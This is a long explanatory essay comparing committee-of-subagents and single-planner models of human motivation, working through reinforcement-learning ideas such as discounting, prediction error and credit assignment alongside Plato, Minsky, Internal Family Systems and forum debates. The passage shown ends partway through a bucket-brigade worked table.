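# Committee or single planner: subagent models of human motivation and the assignment of credit

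## The question and the ideas it rests on

Subagent models of motivation explain a person's actions as the result of several interacting parts of her mind. Each part has its own objective, learns from how well that objective is met, and influences her actions accordingly. A rival family of models instead assumes a single process that forms all the plans and several signals that evaluate them. Both families are meant to explain why people who want several things at once so often drop a long-term plan for an earlier reward.

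Suppose a student needs 30 daily work sessions to finish her thesis. Each session causes her 1 unit of discomfort, and finishing on day 30 brings her 60 units of benefit, such as relief, pride and the degree. (The unit is arbitrary; only the proportions matter.) The benefit exceeds the total discomfort by 30 units. The student can work this out, and if a friend asked, she would say that the thesis is worth writing. But on the first evening she watches a series instead of working, and on the second evening she does it again.

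One way to describe the student's trouble is that parts of her compete. People already talk this way in everyday speech, and Kaj Sotala, who has written at length about multi-agent models of mind, introduces subagents with the expression "one part of me wants X". In a *committee model*, many subagents each receive credit for their own rewards, and a mechanism called the *arbitrator* turns their bids or votes into one action. The student has a part that has learned from comfort and a part that has learned from esteem, and this evening the first part bids higher. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) takes the talk of competing selves literally. When somebody on a diet buys ice cream and later gets up at midnight to eat it, the paper treats the buyer and the eater as two players in a game, with different information, time horizons and preferences. Schrage's buyer and eater act at different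 hours, whereas the student's rival parts are both present at eight in the evening, when she has to choose between the desk and the sofa.

The other description is a *single-planner model*, in which one planner receives conflicting evaluations. The planner thinks of opening the draft, then of the series, and compares them. Several *evaluation signals* respond to each thought. An evaluation signal is a running estimate of how well the plan now in mind would serve one *interest*, meaning one kind of outcome that matters to her, such as food, rest or esteem. The thought of the draft raises the signal for esteem and lowers the signal for rest, and the thought of the series does the opposite. The signals make no plans and have no goals of their own.

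Introspection is a poor way to choose between these descriptions, because being torn would presumably feel much the same under either. Even the phrase about parts fits both. As Sotala points out, the "parts" may just be different sets of beliefs that the same system consults one at a time. The models differ more clearly over learning, meaning what changes in the student's mind after an evening has gone well or badly.

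The idea of a divided mind goes back at least to Plato, who split the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. In the twentieth century Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, described the mind as a society of simple agents, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie as a population of interests that bargain with one another over time. Both families of models now state their claims in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

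### Reward, value and the discount factor

*Reward* is a numerical signal to a learner of how good the present outcome is, positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. For example, the student gets a reward of −1 from each work session. A single number is a simplification for a brain, in which many systems assess sensations and situations at the same time, so it is best treated as a summary of their joint effect. Much of the disagreement over the committee and single-planner models is about how to separate that summary into its parts.

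*Value* is the total future reward that a learner expects from a situation or an action, with later rewards counting for less. Reward and value can easily differ. Suppose the student likes to walk to a bakery three streets away, where a warm bun is worth 10 units to her. The first two streets give her no reward, but she is right to set out because they lead to the third, which ends in a bun. The first two streets have value only because of what follows them.

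How much it comes to depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which a reward's value shrinks for each step of delay. A reward that comes with the present step counts in full. One that comes a step later counts γ times as much, one that comes two steps later γ × γ times as much, and so on:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here V is the value, r₀ is the reward of the present step, r₁ is the reward of the next step, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the last street has a value of 10, the middle street 9 and the first street 8.1. It is shorter and more useful to write the value of where she is now as the present reward plus γ times the value of where she will be next. For the first street, that is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

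At γ = 0 the learner is entirely short-sighted, and the first two streets are worth nothing to her. At γ = 1 all three streets are worth 10, because delay does not reduce their value. For any γ between 0 and 1, each further step reduces the value by the same proportion, whether it is the second step or the two-hundredth. Ainslie rejected this assumption. The calculation of the student's surplus of 30 units used γ = 1, since it weighted a unit of discomfort this evening the same as a unit of satisfaction a month away. A lower γ leaves this evening's −1 unchanged but multiplies the 60 by γ once for every day of waiting.

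### Prediction error

Nobody hands the student these values. She has to estimate them, and the usual account of how she does so relies on *prediction error*: the difference between the value she expected and the value that then appears. In symbols,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward she has just received, V(next) is her estimate for the place she has reached, and V(now) is her earlier estimate for the place she came from. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected and she raises the earlier estimate. If it is negative she lowers it. She moves the estimate only part of the way, because one lucky or unlucky trip should not overturn everything that she has learned before.

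Say that she starts with no expectations, that γ is 0.9, and that she corrects each estimate by half of the error. Her estimates then develop like this:

| | First street | Middle street | Last street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one trip | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After two trips | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three trips | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After very many trips | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

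On the first trip, the only error comes from the bun. The error is 10, and half of it is added to her estimate for the last street, while the estimates for the other two streets stay at zero. On the second trip, she receives no reward when she turns from the middle street into the last one, but she now values the last street at 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so her estimate for the middle street rises by 2.25 before she reaches the bakery. An improvement in expected reward can therefore raise an estimate just as a reward can. Estimates can also fall. If she finds the bakery shut after many trips, the error on the last street is −10, and her estimate for it drops from 10 to 5.

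The table also shows that this simple method is slow, because credit for the bun moves back only one street per trip. That is tolerable with three streets, but a thesis is a chain of thirty sessions. At the same rate, credit would take about thirty theses to reach the first session, and most people write very few.

### Learning with and without a model

The student learned those numbers through repetition alone, without needing a map or any idea of why buns appear at the end of the third street. Learning values this way is called *model-free* learning. *Model-based* learning instead computes the values from knowledge of what leads to what.

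Model-based and model-free learners respond differently to news. Suppose a neighbour tells the learner that the bakery closed for good yesterday. A model-based learner adds the closure to her map, works back from it, and concludes before leaving home that the walk is no longer worthwhile. A purely model-free learner has a stored value of 8.1 for the first street, and the neighbour's remark doesn't change it. She has to walk to the closed bakery, and even then she corrects only her estimate for the last street. It takes further trips for the correction to reach the first street. Psychologists draw much the same distinction between habits and goal-directed action, and they test for it by making an outcome less desirable and watching whether the animal or person keeps working for it.

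Model-based learning is the more sensible of the two on this account, but it takes a lot of computation. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, put the full tree of possible continuations in chess at about 10¹²⁰ branches, too many for any machine to search. A planner therefore has to stop looking ahead at some point and judge how promising the imagined position is. Minsky proposed a unit that learns to evaluate situations from their past association with reward, and a separate device that predicts the likely result of an action. The machine gains some ability to plan by applying the evaluation unit to the predicted result. This is the single-planner model in outline, though later versions have several evaluators instead of one.

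The distinction between a committee and a single planner is separate from the one between model-free and model-based learning. A subagent may look ahead on behalf of its own objective, and a planner may judge its ideas by signals it learned through repetition. The distinction between model-free and model-based learning matters for the student because she has never finished a thesis, so she has learned nothing about day 30 through repetition. The 60 units can influence this evening only through her knowledge of what leads to what, or through resemblance to other things she has finished.

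### Which act, and which part of the mind

All of this is meant to help with a more general problem, credit assignment, which Abram Demski defines in *The Credit Assignment Problem* as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". Somebody works at a task using a strategy made of interacting pieces, gets feedback on how well she is doing, and wants to use it to adjust the strategy. The definition is deliberately broad, so the pieces can be rules, people in a firm or the units of a neural network. In the student's case they include the hour at which she sits down, her habit of checking messages when a paragraph goes badly, and whatever in her head chooses between desk and sofa.

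Now suppose that her supervisor praises a chapter in the third week. Working out which of her earlier acts earned the praise is *temporal* credit assignment, and working out what in her mind the praise should strengthen is *structural* credit assignment. A learner can get one right and the other wrong.

The temporal problem exists because feedback comes late and doesn't show which action caused it. In Demski's example, a learner might take the critical action at time 12 and see no payoff until time 32, after twenty other steps that could equally have produced it. Learning to act is harder in this respect than learning to forecast. Somebody who forecasts sun and gets rain knows which forecast was wrong and what the right one would have been. But the student who gets a lukewarm comment on a chapter never finds out what the supervisor would have said if she had spent those mornings on the other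 chapter.

There are crude ways around this. A learner can credit every act that came before the reward, expecting useless acts to come before bad outcomes just as often, so that their credit and blame cancel out. This works on average but is very noisy, and as far as Demski can tell, it depends on returning to the same situation repeatedly, which a thesis doesn't allow. The learner can also keep a fading trace of her recent acts and give most of the credit to the latest.

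Value estimates work better. If an action raises the expected value of the learner's situation, it was a good action in expectation, and she can credit it immediately, without waiting for time 32. The bakery walk worked this way from the second trip onwards. Neither Demski nor I would call the problem solved, because the method needs good estimates and the learner has to get them from somewhere. If the student's estimate of her prospects hardly changes after an evening's work, the discomfort is nearly all she has to learn from.

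Minsky discusses an early program that shows the structural problem clearly. Richard Friedberg designed it to learn to write other programs. It generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it on a very simple task, such as combining two bits, and noted success or failure. After a success, it made each instruction more likely to appear again in the same place. Friedberg's program eventually solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than chance. Minsky argued that it credited the wrong units. Whether an instruction is good or bad depends on the others in the program, so credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. He made a similar point about a game won after a million decisions. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are largely independent, which they aren't in any interesting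 game.

Demski compares two policies that differ in the size of the unit that gets credit. A firm can promote the employees who do well and dismiss those who do badly, which credits individual parts of the organisation. Customers can take their business to another firm, which credits or blames the whole organisation. John Holland's economy of rules, in which rules paid one another for services, was of the first kind. A learner gets more from each outcome by crediting the parts, provided that it can tell which part did what. Crediting the whole doesn't require knowing this, but learning is slower.

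The structural question has different answers under the committee and single-planner models. Suppose the student goes to the cinema on Tuesday. She gains 3 units of comfort from the film but loses 2 units of esteem because she had promised her supervisor some pages. To keep the numbers small, assume that every expectation starts at zero and, after the outing, changes to match what happened.

In a committee, each subagent receives its own credit. The comfort subagent records +3 for the cinema, the esteem subagent records −2, and neither learns from the other's outcome. This is a stronger assumption than having many subagents. If they all received the same reward, as members of a team do, it might be unclear which had contributed what, but their goals would not conflict. With separate rewards, an outcome can be good for one subagent and bad for another, and next Tuesday they bid against each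 other.

In a single planner, the credit goes to one shared store of values. The outcomes for comfort and esteem combine into a total of +1, and the only process that makes plans now rates going to the cinema slightly higher. Learning also makes the evaluation signals more accurate, but it doesn't give them more influence. The esteem signal now better predicts the loss of esteem from a missed deadline, but it has no more influence over Tuesday evenings than before.

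If the arbitrator adds up the bids, the committee's total is also 3 − 2 = 1, and the student goes back to the cinema under either model. The models differ in what they store after the evening. Suppose the supervisor loses patience, so that the next missed deadline lowers the student's esteem by 5 units, and the student learns from this. The entry in the planner's shared store falls from +1 to −2. The committee's total also falls to −2, but the comfort subagent still bids 3 for the cinema, because the comfort it provides hasn't changed.

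## What makes a part of the mind a subagent

Writers on the divided mind often use "part" for something much simpler than the comfort subagent that keeps bidding 3 for the cinema, and sometimes for something much cleverer. It helps to order these senses from least to most demanding.

A *drive* is a push towards a kind of thing, such as rest, and it grows and fades with the state of the body. Tiredness makes lying down attractive to the student whether or not she has learned anything from past evenings.

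A *habit* is a learned response to a cue. When a paragraph goes badly, a writer reaches for her phone because doing so has brought relief before. She has stored the response but not its purpose, so she may reach for the phone even when she has left it in another room.

An *evaluator* is whatever produces an evaluation signal. It judges the student's thoughts but doesn't push for any action.

A *subagent* does push for actions, and it learns which ones to push for from how well they serve its own objective.

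A *scheming subagent* also has a model of the world, perhaps including the other parts, and can plan several steps towards its objective. A scheming comfort part would foresee at noon that the student will try to open her draft at eight, and would get her to invite a friend over for half past seven.

A committee model needs subagents, but they don't have to scheme. Some of the disagreement over subagents seems to arise because one side argues against subagents that scheme, while the other defends parts of the mind that are closer to drives, whose existence hardly anybody denies.

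### Agents, parts and sub-personalities

Minsky called the members of his society of mind "agents", but he meant less by the word than it suggests. Singh (2003) explains in *Examining the Society of Mind* that an agent is any component of a mental process that is simple enough to understand, about the size of a subroutine in a computer program. The idea grew out of a robot that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert built to copy structures of children's blocks. The robot needed hundreds of little programs, with names like See and Grasp, because no single method worked well. Allen Newell, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, had recommended the opposite design in 1962, a problem solver that was "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". Minsky's agents mostly turn one another on and off. The simplest have nothing that could be called an objective, so even a drive is closer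 to being an agent in the ordinary sense.

Larger assemblies of agents, which Minsky called agencies, come closer to being subagents. One type, the difference-engine, compares the present state with a desired one and switches on methods that reduce the gap, so it has an objective. Another type, the protospecialist, is present in infancy and serves a need such as food or warmth. It is clumsy at first and improves by drawing on agencies that develop later. A protospecialist is roughly a subagent, although Singh doesn't say whether it improves through rewards of its own.

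Minsky's agents can settle disagreements without voting. A managing agent can treat a conflict between two others as a sign that the problem needs restating, and bring in a third agent with a different view of it. In an unpublished draft from the 1970s, Minsky and Papert wrote of "sub-persons" whose inner conversations really happen, but in the same passage they denied that any agent has significant intelligence by itself.

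Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, makes much stronger claims. According to InPsych's *Internal family systems therapy* (2022), Richard Schwartz developed it in the 1980s. Schwartz told Kseib (2021), in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, that people have "internal sub-personalities" from birth, all with valuable qualities, and that trauma later forces some of them into destructive roles. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?*, the therapist asks the client to look inside for the part that is sabotaging her relationship, and she may find a snake named Sabby, who has been protecting her from heartbreak since her last breakup. The client has to discover Sabby rather than make her up, and if she proposes a bargain, she has to find out whether Sabby accepts. A part with a motive, beliefs about what would hurt the client and the ability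 to negotiate is at the top of the scale, with the schemers. Clinical trials can't settle whether such parts exist, since clients might get better whether or not they do.

Sotala thinks the therapy describes something real but doesn't take its books literally. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (2022), he describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. One of the therapy's books has a case study of a person with a "confuser", a part that distracts her when she thinks about something unpleasant. In Sotala's reconstruction, the person once felt uncomfortable, something in her brain happened to make her confused, and the discomfort faded. A learning system registered the relief and learned to bring on the confusion whenever a similar discomfort arose, without any agent intending to confuse her.

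Sotala gives a similar explanation of what happens when the therapist gets her to "talk to" the confuser. It relies on global workspace theory, which holds that separate areas of the brain share information through a store of limited capacity, and that a person is conscious of whatever is in the store. Talking to the confuser brings into this workspace the prediction that confusion will lessen the discomfort. Other systems can then check the prediction against their own information. If they have a better way to get relief, they can change the rule that sets off the confusion. Sotala admits that he doesn't fully understand this step.

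The confuser is therefore a habit that includes a prediction of what the response is good for, which new information can revise. Sotala's general definition of subagents, as components that act independently and may have different goals and beliefs, better fits the higher-level parts that bid for control in his account of motivation. He explains both the confuser and these parts without assuming that any part of the mind is scheming.

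Sotala also offers his own interpretation of why a part can seem like a whole person. If somebody first learned at six that confusion helps, her brain may have stored other feelings and thoughts from that time along with the response. When the response returns, they return too, and she seems to be talking with a six-year-old. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, similarly describes what people call parts as "stuck modes", coherent bundles of emotional reactions. MacIver finds it useful to think of each as a person because it feels like a discrete entity, but thinks that ideally one would have no stuck modes.

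### Plato's thirsty man

None of these writers tries to prove that the mind must have parts. Plato, in *The Republic*, does. In Book IV he gives Socrates an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites.
3. People are sometimes thirsty and yet unwilling to drink.
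4. So whatever in them wants the drink is different from whatever refuses it.

Socrates defends the first premise against apparent counterexamples. When a man stands still but moves his hands and head, one part of him is at rest and another is in motion. When an archer appears to push and pull the bow at once, one hand pushes and the other pulls. A possible objection to the third premise is that people only want what is good, so a person who judges the water to be bad for her no longer wants it. Socrates replies that thirst is a desire simply for drink, not for good drink.

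In this way he separates reason, which forbids the drink, from appetite, which urges it. He uses the case of Leontius to identify a third part, spirit. Leontius passes some executed corpses and longs to look at them, but is disgusted and angry with himself for it. The longing comes from appetite and the anger from spirit. To distinguish spirit from reason, Socrates cites Odysseus, who comes home to find his maids flirting with his enemies and wants to punish them immediately, but judges that he should wait.

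Even if every premise is true, Plato's argument shows only that there are at least two sources of motivation, not that there are two agents. The archer's hands do opposite things, but they don't have aims, and there is only one archer. Similarly, the thought of a glass of water could raise one evaluation signal and lower another. A single planner would then be for the drink in one respect and against it in another, which is all the first premise requires. The argument also depends on a person wanting and refusing the drink at the same time. If her attention switches quickly between her thirst and the reason not to drink, the same thing could do both in turn, and the argument wouldn't show that the mind has parts.

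Elsewhere in the *Republic*, Plato writes as if the parts were agents. *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* (Singpurwalla, 2010) collects the evidence. Each part has its own aim, and the parts can persuade one another and agree. Appetite loves money because money buys what it wants. Socrates compares reason to a human being, spirit to a lion and appetite to a many-headed beast, all inside one person.

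Many commentators think this can't be meant literally, and Singpurwalla sets out three of their objections. If each part has an aim, calculations and desires, it could suffer the same kind of conflict that the parts were meant to explain, and would then need parts of its own, and so on without end. It would also be hard to see how three agents make up one person who is aware at once of what each part wants. And if the real self is reason, it isn't clear why the person should care about the other two parts or be responsible for what they do. The regress stops if each part is simpler than the person whose conflict it explains, as Minsky's agents are, but it is a serious problem for sub-personalities as rich as Schwartz's.

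Singpurwalla suggests that the parts are sources of judgement. Reason judges by calculation, and the lower parts judge by how things appear. A stick half under water looks crooked even to somebody who has measured it and knows it is straight. Likewise, a series can still look like the best use of the evening after the student has worked out that it isn't. Such parts can conflict without being agents, but they are more than drives because they also form beliefs unrelated to desire, such as beliefs about size and shape.

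In *Agency in Plato's Republic*, Bobonich argues that appetite is capable of more than Hendrik Lorenz allows. Lorenz holds that Plato's appetite can't reason from ends to means and that people come to love money because they heard it praised as children. Bobonich answers that children also hear justice praised, but far fewer of them develop an appetite for it. He adds that a slowly learned association between money and pleasure doesn't explain enough either, since a person may feel tempted to cheat on her taxes after one success, or after merely hearing that it pays.

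Bobonich's most interesting case is the ex-smoker who works out an elaborate plan to get cigarettes and then feels a tug to take the first step, while judging throughout that it is best not to smoke. Bobonich argues that the plan can't belong to reason, which is against smoking, so it must belong to appetite, which would mean that appetite can plan. But this assumes that a plan always belongs to the part whose desire it serves. A single planner could have worked it out while preoccupied with the craving and still have judged it a bad idea.

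### Acting for "part of me"

The ex-smoker who buys the cigarettes would be a case of *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement. Akrasia is a puzzle for philosophers who believe both that it happens and that every action follows from a judgement about what is best. Jeff Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, tries to keep both claims. He thinks a person can make two such judgements at once, one for "me" and one for "part of me", and act on the narrower one.

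Sebo imagines somebody who puts her career slightly ahead of her family while at work and her family slightly ahead of her career while at home. She has, in effect, a work self and a family self. A fair compromise between them is to say "I value both equally" and to act on that in both places. The "I" here is a kind of average, which Sebo compares to a centre of gravity. One morning the family self wants to leave for work at ten, though the compromise requires leaving at nine. She may think that she as a person has most reason to leave at nine, and that the part of her now in control has most reason to leave at ten. If she leaves at ten, she acts akratically.

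On this account, akrasia requires that a person differ somewhat between situations, attribute mental states both to her present self and to the person as a whole, reach a different verdict for each, and follow the verdict for her present self. Sebo adds an optional fifth condition, that she believes the person as a whole acted. This belief makes her seem to herself either irrational or compelled, which explains why akrasia is so confusing from the inside. Sebo thinks she may be neither, but that her selves usually have good reason to keep to the compromise, because most of what each wants depends on the other's cooperation.

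One could object that the judgement for "part of me" is based on only some of her reasons, so it isn't a judgement about what is best. Sebo replies that her present self is all of her that exists when she acts, while the person as a whole is an abstraction from many such moments. This reply is more convincing for the commuter, whose values shift between home and office, than for the thesis student, who is drawn to the desk and the sofa in the same minute.

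The work self has beliefs, preferences and foresight, but it has them because it is the whole person at the office. It alternates with the family self, much as Schrage's ice cream buyer alternates with the ice cream eater, rather than competing with it within a single decision. Sebo's selves could therefore be one planner whose priorities change with the setting.

### One planner that changes goals

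Researchers Mateusz Bagiński and Seth Herd defend this view of the mind in the discussion under *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay describes a process that seeks caffeine, settles on coffee and starts a second process to get it. If the coffee machine is broken and tea will do, the coffee process should stop, but an unmanaged agent would keep trying to make the person walk to the coffee shop. The essay therefore suggests that minds have developed ways of managing the subagents they create.

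Bagiński doubted that his mind creates anything like an agent when he wants coffee or dinner. It seemed to him that roughly one system works back from a desired outcome to a choice, and that only the goal in its "goal slot" changes, which would make human agency mostly sequential. Other goals stay active in the background and trigger objections if he does something too bad for them.

Herd, who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades, agreed. He argued that strategic thinking makes heavy use of the global workspace and that the brain can do only one piece of it at a time. Goals compete in parallel, he said, but without strategizing. He called the evidence indirect and named no experiment in the exchange, so his claim is an informed opinion.

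One critic replied that self-deception is too common for this to be right. People seek status and protect their self-image largely at the edge of awareness, and the critic considered these textbook cases of subgoals scheming against each other. Another described her own bedtime as a contest between voters. Some want to sleep because she is tired, some because tomorrow has to go well, and others want to stay up because sleep will bring tomorrow.

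Herd answered that learned associations are enough. Suppose he has come to associate forceful comments on the forum with feeling bad, because people push back, and insightful comments with feeling good. As he drafts a comment and imagines the replies, the reward he predicts rises and falls, so he feels like closing the website one moment and rewording the comment the next. Each feeling is a response to the reward he predicts from what he is imagining. Neither involves a plan, even though it might feel as though two goals were plotting against each other. Herd thinks status-seeking works the same way and can be very effective without multi-step reasoning.

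The discussion also contains a harder case, though the participant who raised it seems to have meant it as an example of sequential agency. Someone who was trying to save money but wanted pizza felt tempted to buy it quickly, so that she wouldn't have time to notice that it would cost money. Associations could explain this too. If thinking about money has often stopped her from buying pizza, and hurrying has got her pizza, she could have learned to hurry without any part of her foreseeing why it works. Associations would explain less if she had invented the trick on the spot. Herd could still reply that she, as a whole person, schemed for the goal while it had her attention and then forgot doing so, since he accepts that this can happen. The ex-smoker's plan could have arisen the same way.

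The critic insisted that low-level drives are separate voters. A defender of the sequential view more or less agreed, but guessed that the drives do perhaps a thousand times less modelling and planning than the person does as a whole. They disagreed more about rewards. Herd thinks one system predicts reward for whatever the person is looking at or thinking about, given her present needs, so she expects little from food when she is full but thirsty. He allowed that separate systems may predict particular emotions, which makes his view similar to that of a single planner judged by several evaluation signals.

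In an older online discussion, the commenter pjeby called agency an unnecessary hypothesis, though he didn't claim that subagents are unreal. He argued that akrasia can be explained just by assuming that several programs can be active in parallel and that consciousness helps to manage the conflicts between them. He also thought the idea of subagents was harmful, because people who blame another agent for wanting to surf the net can feel superior to it and keep the problem. Another commenter pointed out that some therapies seem to help by getting people to accept both sides of a conflict as selves. Sotala likewise finds that the method works better if one treats the parts as real people, even if they aren't.

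Pjeby added that, in his experience, people can make almost any model of the brain seem true by thinking and acting as if it were. If that is right, a therapy client who looks for a sub-personality will probably find one, and her sincere belief that she discovered it is only weak evidence that it existed before she looked.

### Three questions to ask of a part

A better test is to ask whether the part has its own objective, its own credit and its own planning.

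A part of the mind has its own objective if it keeps pushing towards the same kind of outcome when the usual means is unavailable. If the student locks her phone away and only keeps reaching for it, a habit explains her behaviour. If she instead turns on the radio and then checks the fridge, part of her is seeking comfort in any form.

A part of the mind has its own credit if an outcome changes what that part pushes for without changing what the other parts push for. This is hard to see from outside, because the student's return to the cinema fits both the committee model and the single-planner model.

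A part of the mind does its own planning if it can work out new steps towards its objective while the person is thinking about something else. A plan that a person made while she was longing for a cigarette doesn't count, even if she has forgotten making it.

A part with an objective and credit is a subagent, and if it also does its own planning it is a schemer. The candidates compare like this:

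| | Own objective | Own credit | Own planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's simplest agents | No | No | No |
| Sotala's confuser | Barely: relief from discomfort | Yes: relief strengthened it | No |
| Schwartz's sub-personalities | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if they really negotiate |
| Plato's appetite, as Bobonich reads it | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Sebo's work self | Yes | Unclear | Only as the whole person at work |
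| Herd's competing goals | Yes | No: one system predicts reward | No |

Schwartz, Plato and Sebo say a lot about what the parts of the mind want and how they reason, but much less about how a good or bad outcome changes each part. A committee model has to explain how the parts learn, and it can do so without assuming that any of them schemes.

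## A committee of parts that bid for action and learn from their own rewards

A committee can be as small as two parts and an arbitrator. Suppose the student has a free evening and can work at her desk, watch a series, or take an article to a café. Her comfort part and her esteem part each estimate how much of their own kind of reward every option would bring, counting what is likely to follow from it:

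| | Desk | Series | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Esteem | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These estimates serve as bids. If the arbitrator adds them up for each option, the student works. If it picks the option with the highest single bid, she watches the series, because comfort bids 5 for it. The arbitrator could also compare what each part would lose by missing its favourite option. Comfort loses 6 units if she works, and esteem loses 7 if she watches the series. Each loses only 4 if she goes to the café, so an arbitrator that minimises the largest loss sends her there. The same two parts can produce any of the three evenings, so a committee model predicts very little until it specifies the arbitrator's rule.

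Say the arbitrator adds up the bids and the student works, but the session goes badly and brings her no esteem at all. Each part now computes a prediction error from its own reward:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Qᵢ

This is the earlier formula with a separate copy for each part i, where Qᵢ is that part's estimate for the action she took. Vᵢ(next) is hard to estimate because it depends on which part gets its way next. To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores everything after this evening and has each part correct half of its error. Comfort expected −1 and got −1, so its estimates stay the same. Esteem expected 4 and got 0, so its estimate for the desk drops to 2. The next evening the desk has a total of 1 and the series wins with 2, although nothing about comfort has changed.

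Neither part needs to know that the other exists. Each needs only its own reward and a record of what the student did.

### Bids in the brain

Sotala applies this idea to people in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. He draws on a theory about the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. On this theory, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against a course of action, and connections loop back so that a strong bid suppresses the systems behind its rivals. This lets a small lead grow into a clear win, which wouldn't happen if the brain added up the bids only once. In Sotala's example, a person's hunger system suppresses her threat system while she eats in peace. When a velociraptor crashes through the window, the threat system bids so strongly that the suppression reverses, and she runs.

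Bids also carry different weights, because some concerns, such as immediate survival, matter more than others, and some parts have gained influence through past rewards. Sotala gives the example of wanting to let his mind wander when he is bored instead of checking his phone. At first the old habit wins before he notices. If he does notice, more goal-directed systems can bid for letting his mind wander. If that feels better, learning in the basal ganglia gives the new habit's bids more weight, until it wins without help from those systems. Sotala suggests that a further system may track which parts have predicted best in each kind of situation and weight their bids accordingly.

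The student wonders why she doesn't do what she knows to be best. Sotala would therefore reply that she doesn't know it, because only some of her subsystems are convinced that working is best, and the system as a whole sticks with the old behaviour. Akrasia, in his words, "is subagent disagreement about what to do". The evidence for choosing comfort is hundreds of pleasant evenings, while the case for working on the thesis rests on an argument about something she has never done.

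This answer fits whatever she does. If she works, esteem must have had more weight, and if she doesn't, comfort must have had more. The weights explain her behaviour only if something other than the behaviour determines them. Sotala's suggestion about past accuracy could determine them, because it implies that a part loses influence after a run of bad predictions, even when its goal is as desirable as ever.

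Sotala gives the heaviest weights to what he calls protectors, parts that keep a person out of situations that were once catastrophic. He imagines a man, Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to refuse requests. One protector makes him agree to all of them. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask. This doesn't fully work either, so a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for letting people down. Each later protector limits the harm done by the one before it, but the planning part of Eric's mind can't see what the first one is for and so can't easily replace it.

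Parts may also have to influence one another indirectly. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Minsky describes getting sleepy over a problem and keeping himself awake by imagining that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, though Challenger had never been interested in that sort of problem. In his account, his agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep. He thinks Work couldn't switch Sleep off directly because a person with that power would soon wear out their body. Sotala's model allows a milder version of this, in which vividly imagining good health can get more systems to bid for exercise, but only to the extent that they find the outcome plausible.

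### Evidence instead of bids

In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2021) is unconvinced by talk of warring subagents and doubts that childhood trauma explains his aversion to doing the dishes. He proposes that three processes compete to determine what a person does. One is a standing presumption in favour of not moving, another is a reinforcement learner that favours whatever has brought the most reward, and the third is conscious reasoning about the right thing to do. In his account, all three supply evidence to the basal ganglia, which weigh it the way the brain weighs ambiguous sights and sounds and select the action that seems best.

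Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true. Here the claim is that the student should get up and work. The presumption against moving puts the odds at 4 to 1 against. Her past experience of drafts and series counts against working by another 8 to 1, and her reasoning about the degree counts in favour by 16 to 1. The result is 32 to 16, or 2 to 1, against working, so she stays on the sofa. If her supervisor sets a deadline for tomorrow, which raises the force of her reasoning to 64 to 1, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour, and she gets up. Alexander explains in a similar way why some alcoholics stop drinking only after they "hit bottom". They find the rewards of alcohol so convincing that good reasons for stopping aren't enough, though overwhelming ones may be.

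He thinks dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulants, which raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, help people study but can also make them overconfident. Antipsychotics lower dopamine, and patients on very high doses might sit motionless in a chair without getting up to eat. But dopamine could just as well represent the size of a bid, so these effects don't favour evidence over bidding.

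Sotala replied that he wasn't sure the two models really differed, since a brain region's bid to flee already reflects both how much safety matters and how likely danger is. Another reader argued that an internal market can be a way of carrying out Bayesian inference, so the brain could be doing both. The student's evening shows how, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In powers of two, her three pieces of evidence are −2, −3 and +4, which add up to −1. The deadline raises the third to +6 and the total to +1. An arbitrator that added bids of those sizes would send her to the sofa or the desk on the same evenings as Bayesian inference would.

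They seem right about the choice, but the models can still differ in what happens afterwards. In Alexander's theory, the bidders all give evidence about which action is best, and a single reinforcement learner receives rewards of every kind, so the bidders aren't subagents with rewards of their own. If reasoning loses tonight, the other evidence has outweighed it, but no separate interest has lost a reward.

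### Paying parts for results

Neither Sotala nor Alexander explains in detail how credit reaches an early step when the reward comes only at the end. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) gives an exact procedure. The system consists of simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a number called its strength. When a rule's condition is met, it bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders act. (More specific rules bid a larger fraction, which the example below leaves out.) When a rule acts, the amount it bid is subtracted from its strength and added to the strength of the rules that set things up for it. It then receives the bids of the rules that act next. Any reward from outside goes to the rules active at that moment.

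A writer might have three rules: sit down at the desk at eight o'clock, open the draft once at the desk, and write a paragraph once the draft is open. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. A finished paragraph brings a reward of 50.

| | Sit down | Open the draft | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one evening | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After two evenings | 100 | 104 | 176 |
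| After three evenings | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
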